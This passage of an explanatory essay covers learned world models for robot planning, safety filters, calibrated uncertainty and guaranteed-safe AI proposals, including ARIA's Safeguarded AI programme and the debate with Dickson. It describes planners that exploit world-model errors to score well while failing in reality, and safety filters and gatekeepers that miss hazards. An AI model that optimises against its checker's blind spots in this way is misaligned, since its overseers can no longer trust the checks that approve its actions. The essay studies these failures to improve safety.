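
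To plan, the user supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner looks for movements a₁, …, a_T that minimise

‖latent state predicted after a₁, …, a_T − latent state of the photograph‖.

The planner uses the cross-entropy method, which predicts the outcomes of 800 random movements, keeps the movements with the best predicted outcomes and draws the next 800 from around them. After ten rounds, the arm makes the movement at the centre of the final group, takes a new picture and starts again. This is close to a consequence engine's loop, but the planner generates its own candidates and scores them on progress towards a goal instead of danger.

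Assran and colleagues tested the model on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. In 20 trials each, the arms picked up and placed a cup 80% of the time and a box 65% of the time. The researchers had to supply photographs of the intermediate stages, and they tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. In one laboratory they also tested Cosmos, a video model they had trained further on recordings of the same type of arm.

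| One laboratory, 10 trials per task | V-JEPA 2 | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 0% |
| Predictions per action | 8,000 | 800 |
| Planning time per action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |

The e-puck's engine would have completed 32 cycles in 16 seconds and 480 in four minutes. A person can walk 22 metres in 16 seconds. Each plan covered only one movement of at most 13 centimetres.

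But V-JEPA 2 spends most of its planning time on the search. The model makes 500 predictions a second on one graphics card. If it kept that rate with smaller batches, a consequence engine with 30 fixed actions could predict the results of each one two seconds ahead within the half-second cycle. Cosmos would need nine seconds to predict one step for all 30. A latent-state model is therefore nearly fast enough for a consequence engine with a short horizon.

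### Testing robots inside generated video

Speed matters less if the predictions are made before the robot is put to use. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) trained the video model Veo further on robot recordings and used it to test control programs for a two-armed robot. The control program receives Veo's pictures as if they came from the robot's cameras and chooses the next movements, and Veo then generates the next pictures from those movements. Each test lasts eight seconds, and people judge whether the robot succeeded.

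The team compared these tests with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. Veo ranked eight versions of the control program accurately on five tasks, although it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. It also predicted which changes to a scene would reduce success the most. Distracting toys had the smallest effect and unfamiliar objects the largest. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86.

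The team then used image editing to add hazards to the scenes. In one generated video, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside. When the team recreated both scenes with props, the real robot made the same mistakes. Nobody had written a physical model of hands or scissors, so this is good evidence that learned models can reveal dangers that a hand-built simulator would leave out. These tests don't show how many dangers the video model misses.

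Recordings can also contain human habits. Assran and colleagues tested how well V-JEPA 2 could predict a cook's next action one second ahead, from a list of 3,568 possible actions. The right action was among its top five guesses about 40% of the time, averaged over types of action, a 44% relative improvement on the previous record. Accuracy fell when the model predicted further ahead. The test covered only kitchens and involved no robot, so it does not show how people would react to one.

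### Robots that plan with learned models

Several systems from 2026 choose actions much as the e-puck does. *WB-RSI* (2026) describes a humanoid that lists a few candidate actions and drops any that exceed its workspace limits or match a recorded failure. A video model predicts the result of each remaining action, and a scorer estimates progress on the task. If no candidate passes the checks, a general-purpose AI model uses the current camera images to choose an action. A system meant to prevent harm should probably stop the robot instead.

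In *Learning What Actions Change* (2026), five versions of a control program propose actions, a world model generates a video of each, and another network estimates which will succeed. A two-armed robot had to open a bin and throw away two items. Training the world model to reproduce the effects of actions more accurately raised the robot's success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points.

*PILOT* (2026) reports real-robot tests with 20 trials per task, in which the model predicted two steps ahead. The planner completed no trials when given only a photograph of the final goal. Generated pictures of intermediate goals raised its success rate to 55%. Planning remains slow. On one task, the full system did best with about 10 seconds of planning, or 20 e-puck cycles, when an existing control program supplied the first guess. Without that guess, it needed about 32 seconds.

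*WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports planning five to ten times faster than with an earlier video model, but planning is still too slow for the robot to consider more than one short block of actions. WEAVER's predicted success rates have a correlation of 0.87 with real ones, which makes the model useful for comparing control programs. But the correlation doesn't show whether a particular prediction is right, which matters when a robot is about to act.

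*Verify2Act* (2026) uses a world model to check plans for moving objects before a robot carries them out. This adds 24 seconds to each planning call, which takes 3.4 seconds without the world model. In one run the check rejected a plan that would have left a red block on the wrong side of a blue one, and the robot carried out the next plan instead. When the researchers tried a different world model in the same system, its approval was no evidence that a plan would work, since approved plans succeeded 59% of the time and plans carried out without approval succeeded 67% of the time.

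These robots can wait between movements because the objects on a table stay where they are. A person walking towards a hole doesn't.

### Plausible but wrong

Errors accumulate in learned models as they do in hand-built ones. V-JEPA 2's training included two-step predictions to limit this, but Assran and colleagues still found that accuracy fell over longer rollouts. A ten-second rollout would take 40 steps and last longer than the four-second clips used in training.

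A learned model can also produce a convincing picture that breaks the laws of physics. In one of the Gemini Robotics Team's videos, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper handles something else. *Grounded in Contact* (2026) deals with predictions in which objects float or pass through each other. On a real robot, one model predicted success for 12 of the 15 pick-ups it selected, but only seven succeeded. Models that predicted a range of outcomes succeeded about twice as often.

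Such errors are most dangerous when they hide an accident. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must avoid a rectangular area. The model's training data never showed the car entering that area. Given an action that would drive the car in, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so a consequence engine using this model would have approved the action.

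Recordings of accidents are scarce because people try to prevent accidents. For *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) recorded 150 spills, 150 successful lifts and 1,000 random movements to teach a robot arm not to spill a bag of Skittles. *World Action Planner* (2026) describes a model that needed only ten failed attempts to adapt to a real robot's surroundings and then correctly predicted a placement it had never seen. Ten failures with a can do little harm, but engineers cannot let a robot injure ten people to improve its model of them. They could use actors, dummies or simulated accidents, but the training data would then differ from real accidents, which brings back the reality gap.

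The latent state can also leave out a hazard that is visible in the camera images. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, trained a model on a ball moving through a maze with a randomly placed block. They compared 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. A safety check based on the model's latent state returned the same result for both scenes in every pair, because the latent state had not kept the block that was visible in the images.

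### Why planners find the errors

Suppose a robot can stop, turn left or turn right. Its world model accurately predicts the danger of stopping or turning left, because the training data contain many examples of both. Turning right leads somewhere unfamiliar, and the model's danger score for it is off by 6, too high as often as too low.

| Action | True danger | Predicted danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 3 |
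| Turn left | 4 | 4 |
| Turn right | 8 | 2 or 14 |

The model's danger score for turning right is correct on average. But the robot picks the action with the lowest score, so it turns right half the time, and whenever it does, the model has underestimated the danger. Its choices have an average true danger of 5.5, compared with 3 if it always stopped. Considering more actions makes the problem worse. If ten actions were as unfamiliar as the right turn, with independent errors, the robot would pick one of them 99.9% of the time.

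*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes a mismatch between how world models are trained and how planners use them. Engineers usually train the models on recordings of competent behaviour, but a planner selects whatever movements improve its score, including ones unlike anything in the recordings.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the effect by carrying out a planner's best plan after every round of its search. In one task, a simulated agent had to get through a door into another room. The plans succeeded in 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model predicted that they were getting closer to the goal. Among plans for problems that the search had already solved once, the predicted score distinguished failures from successes no better than chance.

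The researchers traced this failure to the training data, in which the recorded positions changed only half as fast as the pictures showed. The planner exploited the resulting error by choosing movements that were too large. Correcting the data raised success from 39% to 82%. Such failures are common but not universal. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

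As with evolved controllers, the risk is smaller for a consequence engine with 30 fixed actions, because it compares far fewer options than this planner, which tried 9,000 sequences in 30 rounds. Planning again after each attempt also helps, although it can't undo an injury caused by the first attempt. When Tian and colleagues stopped each search after ten rounds and let the agent plan a second time, the success rate rose from 54% to 88%.

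Tian and colleagues' remedy is to check each plan against the states the model predicts for it. A small network estimates how far the robot would have to move between those states. If the estimate doesn't match the planned movements, the method penalizes the plan. The check raised success in the door task from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time in the cases they timed. It gave no significant gain where the planner already worked well.

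### Uncertainty and latent safety filters

A common way to detect unreliable predictions is to train several models, called an ensemble, and see whether they disagree. In the example with three actions, a robot with five models could be set to turn right only if all five gave that action a low danger score. If their errors were independent, all five would do so 3% of the time, instead of 50% with one model. But if they had all learned the same mistake from the same data, the figure would still be 50%. In Tian and colleagues' door task, penalising disagreement among five models raised success to 61%, less than the researchers' own check achieved.

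Nakamura and colleagues built a safety filter on latent states. People label pictures of failures, such as spilled sweets, and a network learns to recognise the latent states that match them. A second network estimates V, the safety margin from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, using the world model to predict the next state. It can only approximate V because a latent state can have hundreds of numbers, too many to compute V on a grid. The calculation also uses the model's expected prediction instead of the worst possible disturbance.

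The filter can detect that a spill has become unavoidable before any sweets leave the bag. Nakamura and colleagues tested it with a control program that lifted the bag by its closed end. The robot spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it, and in three of those four only one sweet fell out. The filter ran 15 times a second, much faster than the planners, because the networks had learned V in advance and each check needed only one predicted step.

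The same filter worked with bags of a different colour but failed to stop spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. In *AnySafe* (2025), while the robot is operating, the user can show such a filter a picture of an outcome to avoid, so engineers don't have to train a new filter for every kind of harm. The world model still has to predict that outcome correctly.

Seo and colleagues extended the filter to steer the robot away from unfamiliar states, where its model can't predict what will happen. The extended filter treats strong disagreement in an ensemble as a failure in its own right. They tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack without toppling it.

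| Over 1,000 starting positions | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| The same, avoiding unfamiliar states | 72% | 20% | 8% |

However, all the models in an ensemble can make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a simulated car on a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The models had all learned the lower speed, so their predictions agreed, and the car crashed. Their method instead compares each predicted latent state with the one computed from the next camera image. The recent errors set a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius.

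In 480 runs on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato into a bin, their filter took 40 milliseconds per step. When the researchers fed it outdated camera images, it prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative did. But it can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, so on the slippery patch it reacts after the car has begun to slide. In a simulated test with deliberately distorted predictions, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures, though its robot often stalled.

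### Does calibration restore a guarantee?

These methods set their thresholds by conformal prediction, but their guarantees cover different things. Seo and colleagues calibrate only on familiar data, so their guarantee limits how often the filter flags familiar situations as unfamiliar, but not how many dangerous situations it misses.

Cao and Bansal's guarantee limits the share of steps in which the prediction error exceeds the filter's radius. With the settings from their robot experiment, this share has at least a 75% chance of staying below 56% over a ten-second run. This limit is far too weak to rule out an accident, and the theorem allows the large errors to occur in the steps just before one. Cao and Bansal say that their method offers no formal guarantee of safety.

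Mootz and colleagues' calibration comes closest to what a designer would want. They set the threshold using past hazards, so that the filter should accept a new hazard at most 2% of the time. They compared filters on three latent states: the world model's own, one from a model also trained to predict hazards, and one from a separate network trained only for safety.

| Latent state used by the filter | All hazards accepted | Hazards from the block accepted | Safe actions refused |
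|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% |

All three filters met the 2% target to within sampling error. The filter that couldn't detect the block met it even though it accepted 15% of the hazards the block caused, because walls caused most of the other hazards and it handled those well. Even if a filter accepted exactly 2% of hazards, a robot that met 50 independent hazards would have a 64% chance of accepting at least one.

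The guarantee also doesn't cover planned actions. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, but a planner selects actions by their predicted scores, which favours those the model gets wrong. They leave extending the guarantee to planned actions for future work. In their own test with a planner, the filter with the separate safety network still reduced collisions with walls from 37% of runs to 6%, and with the block from 11% to 1%. The ball reached its goal as often as it did without a filter.

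Calibrated uncertainty therefore makes failures rarer, and much rarer in some tests, but it doesn't restore the guarantee that a filter gives when its model is known and disturbances are bounded. A robot near people can keep such a filter to prevent collisions and use a learned model to reject other actions, such as one that would spill hot soup. If the learned model can only veto actions, its mistakes can't make the robot break the separation rule, but this protection doesn't extend to rescues.

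## What would guaranteed-safe AI require of a world model?

A safety filter comes with a proof because engineers can state how hard a robot brakes and how fast a person might approach. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving AI systems in general this kind of assurance. In this approach, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then works out whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure that other people can check.

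They argue that testing alone can't provide this. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers, for example, may become more aggressive once they are used to the car.

In the formal definition, π is the system's way of choosing actions and m is the world model. The specification gives a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that somebody gets hurt. The verifier calculates this number or a bound on it, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range. The number therefore describes what happens in m and applies to real people only to the extent that m represents the real world accurately.

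### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgements of a group of people | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
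| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic with some learned concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Rules composed by AI from parts that people have audited | The same search, using the system's internal states |
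| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures are most likely |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

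A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Designers can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling a robot's sensors more rigorously than the people around it.

### Where a consequence engine falls short

In a consequence engine, the simulator is the world model, the danger scores act as the specification, and the action evaluator acts as the verifier. The e-puck's danger scores would be at about level 3, since the designers wrote them by hand for falls and collisions. Experts could read and audit its simulator. The evaluator would be at about level 1, because a single rollout is only one test of an action. Replacing the simulator with a learned video model would lower the world model to level 1 as well.

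The engine's predictions also come with no measure of uncertainty. In Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, a world model returns a set of probability distributions for each state and action. A single distribution is enough when the odds are known, such as a 10% chance that a person turns left. If the chance is only known to lie between 1% and 20%, the set contains a distribution for every value in that range, and a cautious verifier uses 20%. The e-puck's simulator returned only one future, in which the person walked straight ahead.

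Even with a better model, the engine would have to account for every future the model allows. Safety filters and worst-case shields already do this for collisions, so they are small examples of guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues list probabilistic guarantees of collision avoidance among the specifications that engineers can often write today.

A system must also be able to satisfy its specification completely, whereas an engine searches for the action with the lowest danger score. This makes the engine more likely to exploit its model's errors than a robot that accepts any action below a fixed risk.

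Dalrymple and colleagues give a household robot as one example. The specification requires that no harm comes to humans, and the world model covers the layouts of homes, household tasks and the robot's own constraints. They don't say how the model would represent the people in the home.

### A bound from several hypotheses

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues studied how a verifier could limit the risk of harm when nobody knows which world model is right. They compare the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence, one of whom is right. If the committee averages its predictions, the other members may outvote that person, so it should act on the most pessimistic prediction to ensure that the true risk can't be higher than its estimate.

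Listening to every pessimist would rule out almost everything, so Bengio and colleagues exclude theories that the evidence has made implausible. They start with a prior probability for each hypothesis and update it by Bayes' rule after every observation. They then rank the hypotheses from most to least probable and keep the nth one if

P(n) ≥ α × (P(1) + P(2) + … + P(n)).

The estimate of risk is the highest chance of harm under any hypothesis that remains. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds this estimate, provided that

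α < δ × (prior probability of the true hypothesis).

Suppose a robot is planning to drive past a pedestrian and initially assigns equal probability to three hypotheses. After observing the pedestrian for a while, it has these figures.

| Hypothesis about the pedestrian | Probability now | Chance of harm if the robot drives past |
|---|---|---|
| Walks straight on | 90% | 0.1% |
| Sometimes turns at the door | 8% | 5% |
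| Sometimes steps back suddenly | 2% | 40% |

The probability-weighted average risk is 1.3%, so a robot that used this average with a 2% risk limit would drive past. For 95% confidence in the bound, α must be less than 0.05 × 1/3, or about 1.7%. With α at 1.6%, all three hypotheses remain and the estimated risk is 40%, so the robot waits.

If the pedestrian next does something half as likely under the third hypothesis as under the other two, that hypothesis's probability falls to 1% and the robot drops it. The estimate is then 5%, which is still too high. The robot can drive past only when it has also nearly ruled out a turn at the door, or when the pedestrian has gone.

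The theorem holds even if the observations depend on each other and on the robot's own behaviour, which matters because people react to robots. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from an unchanging source, but it applies only after "enough" data, and a designer can't use it to work out how much that is.

Both results require the true hypothesis to have a prior probability above zero. If the pedestrian is about to faint and no hypothesis includes fainting, the 40% is not a valid bound. More data may not reveal the omission. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true hypothesis is missing and the observations are independent, belief settles on the hypotheses that best predict the observations. Nearly all observations of a pedestrian show ordinary walking, so the robot could become almost certain of a hypothesis that describes walking well but omits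 fainting.

Designers can add a vague hypothesis to the robot's set, such as "the person may do anything within their physical limits". The robot is then about as cautious as a worst-case filter until it drops that hypothesis and relies on the specific ones again.

The theorem also assumes exact calculation. Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated game with ten possible actions, each with an unknown average reward. A hidden list of ten binary values determined the rewards, so there were 1,024 hypotheses. The game ended in an explosion if the reward on any turn exceeded a threshold. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns.

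With α near zero, the rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near one, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the rule performed about as well as averaging the hypotheses, sometimes better and sometimes worse. This result is discouraging, given that the true hypothesis was always on the list and the program could calculate every probability. It also follows from the condition on α. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005, so a hypothesis with a probability of one in 20,000 can still block an action.

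The paper lists overcaution first among six open problems. It also mentions the difficulty of computing the probabilities and finding the most cautious plausible hypothesis in time. A consequence engine would need separate rollouts for each hypothesis. With three hypotheses, the e-puck's budget of 30 rollouts would allow only one rollout per hypothesis for each of ten actions, which is far too few to estimate a 0.1% risk.

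### What Safeguarded AI has changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a programme to build tools for this approach, with Dalrymple as its first director. In 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

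Two parts of that plan have changed. ARIA cancelled a planned machine-learning project and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof, because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities the project would have developed (ARIA, 2025). In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan she published as the new director, Ammann (2026) judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

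The tools are still in development. The plan includes a common language for models that mix software, physics and chance, a database that can require a valid proof before accepting new information, and ways for people to inspect the assumptions. ARIA has committed all the money for this work, and the programme ends in late 2027. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Robots in human environments appear only in a list of possible applications.

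One part of the plan, the use of certificates, could still help robots. A certificate is a mathematical function whose existence proves that a system is safe. Finding one is hard but checking it is much easier, so a neural network can propose a certificate and a smaller trusted program can check it. Certificates could restore the guarantee that is lost when neural networks approximate reachability, as long as the equations describe the robot correctly.

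Starting with software is sensible because the world model is already available there, but it postpones the part of the original proposal that a robot near people needs most.

### Cheaper proofs for software

The proofs themselves have become much cheaper to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, and Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the cost had put them out of reach for almost everyone.

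The proofs covered 239 entry points where automated tests already fed the libraries unusual inputs to try to crash them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs show the compiled programs finish without a crash, memory error or failed check for every input under 64 megabytes. Testing could never try all of those inputs. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years.

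Nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning if a program checks its proofs. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so the AI has to try again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the same approach in mathematics, where Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The proof is 13 million lines long.

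AI-assisted proofs could remove one of the limits on verifying consequence engines. Model checking of the NAO humanoid's program stopped at three tasks. A general proof about the program could cover any number of tasks, and AI can now do much of the work of writing one. AI could also prove that a safety filter's code calculates the required separation correctly for every possible measurement.

Neither proof would show that a pedestrian keeps to 1.6 metres a second. The library proofs rely on a model of a processor and its operating system, and they work because the processor's designers decide what each instruction does, whereas nobody has decided what a pedestrian does. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification and the model. For a robot near people,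 most of the difficulty already lay in the specification and the model.

### Proofs about symbols and the physical world

Andrew Dickson made the fullest case against the proposal in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers can at best prove things about rough approximations of the world over short periods. For example, engineers verified that the software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, would not fail because of internal bugs. But according to one analysis he cites, software accounted for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, and the proof did not cover the rest.

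Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone who proves that a system is safe relative to a world model still has to show that the model matches reality, so he thinks the proof only moves the problem. He would rather people spent the time examining particular threats directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that the guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If this chance is at most ε in each step, a system proved safe in the model stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least

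(1 − ε)^n.

For half-second steps and an ε of 1 in 1,000, this gives 98% over a ten-second rollout but less than 0.1% over an hour. Guaranteeing 99% over an hour requires an ε of about 1.4 in a million. To show this by observation with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 300 hours without a model error.

That is feasible for a deliberately loose model, such as one that assumes only that nobody in a factory hall walks faster than a certain speed. It is hopeless for a model that predicts each person's path, which would be wrong within minutes. Both sides are therefore partly right. A braking filter provides Dickson's short-term guarantees about approximations, which are worth having. His objection is much stronger against a guarantee covering everything a household robot might do in a year. Even the 300 hours count only if the robot later works in similar conditions.

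Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, defended the proposal in a reply to Dickson. He argued that physicists have a complete formal account of everyday phenomena, and that engineers should design systems whose safety is easy to verify. Another commenter answered that engineers rarely derive large-scale behaviour from basic physics and usually rely on measurements. The commenter is right about robots, since nobody calculates the grip of a rubber wheel on a wet floor from particle physics.

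Omohundro's advice about design is more useful. If a robot is light, slow and soft, a crude model is enough to show that it can't hit anyone hard. Designers can often make the robot simpler to model, even though they can't make people simpler to model.

### People and starting conditions

Dickson also thinks that the most concerning threats are too complex to model. He argues that showing a new virus is harmless would require simulating a human body for years, whereas one of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell. A commenter objected that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed something much narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens.

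The objection is fair, and the same distinction applies to robots. A filter that keeps a robot away from people doesn't need a model of the brain. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest listing each person's possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. Worst-case filters treat people the same way, so this approach also makes robots freeze in crowds.

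Even a perfect model needs the right starting state. Dickson points out that collecting this information is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling, and complains that Dalrymple and colleagues deal with it in a footnote. They propose inferring the unknown conditions from data and being suitably conservative about what remains uncertain.

For positions and speeds, that answer is good enough. A wider margin could have covered the tracker's misalignment in the corridor experiment. The answer is less convincing for facts that the robot can't sense. A bump that scores 4 for a healthy adult might break an older person's hip. If the robot assumes that everyone is frail, it will never step into someone's path to keep them from falling. If it doesn't assume this, its guarantee excludes the people who most need protection. A narrow setting can help. For example, a care home could tell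 the robot which residents are frail.

### Defining harm

Dickson and his commenters also doubt that anyone can specify harm. One commenter says that designers can feasibly prove a program always does what they want, but that to prove it never damages anything else, they would have to describe every way the rest of the world could go wrong.

As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues define an event as harming someone if its outcome is worse for them than a default level of well-being and a different event would have led to a better outcome. The thought experiment with the hole shows that the choice of default strongly affects what counts as harm. An unhurt person might have a well-being of 1, a person in a low-speed collision 0.6 and a person who falls 0.

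If the default is 1, a robot that stands still while the person falls has harmed them, because the collision would have been better. A robot that causes the collision has done no harm, because every other action would have led to a fall. If the default is instead what would have happened without the robot, it is 0, and standing still harms nobody. The definition is precise, but people still have to decide whether the robot has a duty to rescue.

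Ammann gives a different example of a specification, an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. A robot that never moves would always satisfy this limit, even if many people fell.

The best response to the difficulty of defining harm is to specify something narrower, such as a minimum distance, a maximum force or a forbidden area. Such rules can protect people from being hit or crushed, and a verifier can check whether a robot follows them. But they don't cover distress, lost privacy or a failure to help, so proving that a robot follows them doesn't prove that it is safe in every respect. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide which risks are acceptable, ideally through collective deliberation. ARIA has funded six teams to connect specifications with social values, law and governance.

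### Keeping the guarantee valid

A proof also has to describe the machine in use. Dickson asks how anyone would know that a physical device matches the one in the proof, with no hidden defects or changes. He expects such guarantees to need intensive and continuous inspection. This is a real burden, but a familiar one for robots. Brakes, for example, wear with use, and technicians can measure stopping distances at regular intervals.

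Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system for signs that its world model is wrong, and switching to a trustworthy backup if any appear. They also suggest putting a time limit on the guarantee. When it expires, the system would shut down or enter a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again. A safety filter does something similar many times a second.

Monitoring works best for faults that develop gradually, such as a lengthening stopping distance. If something unexpected happens suddenly, safety depends on how much protection the backup still provides. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car, whose backup has a smaller specification and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings. A backup that brakes is often enough for a small delivery robot, but a robot halfway through lifting a patient can't safely stop or let go, so its backup needs its own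 world model.
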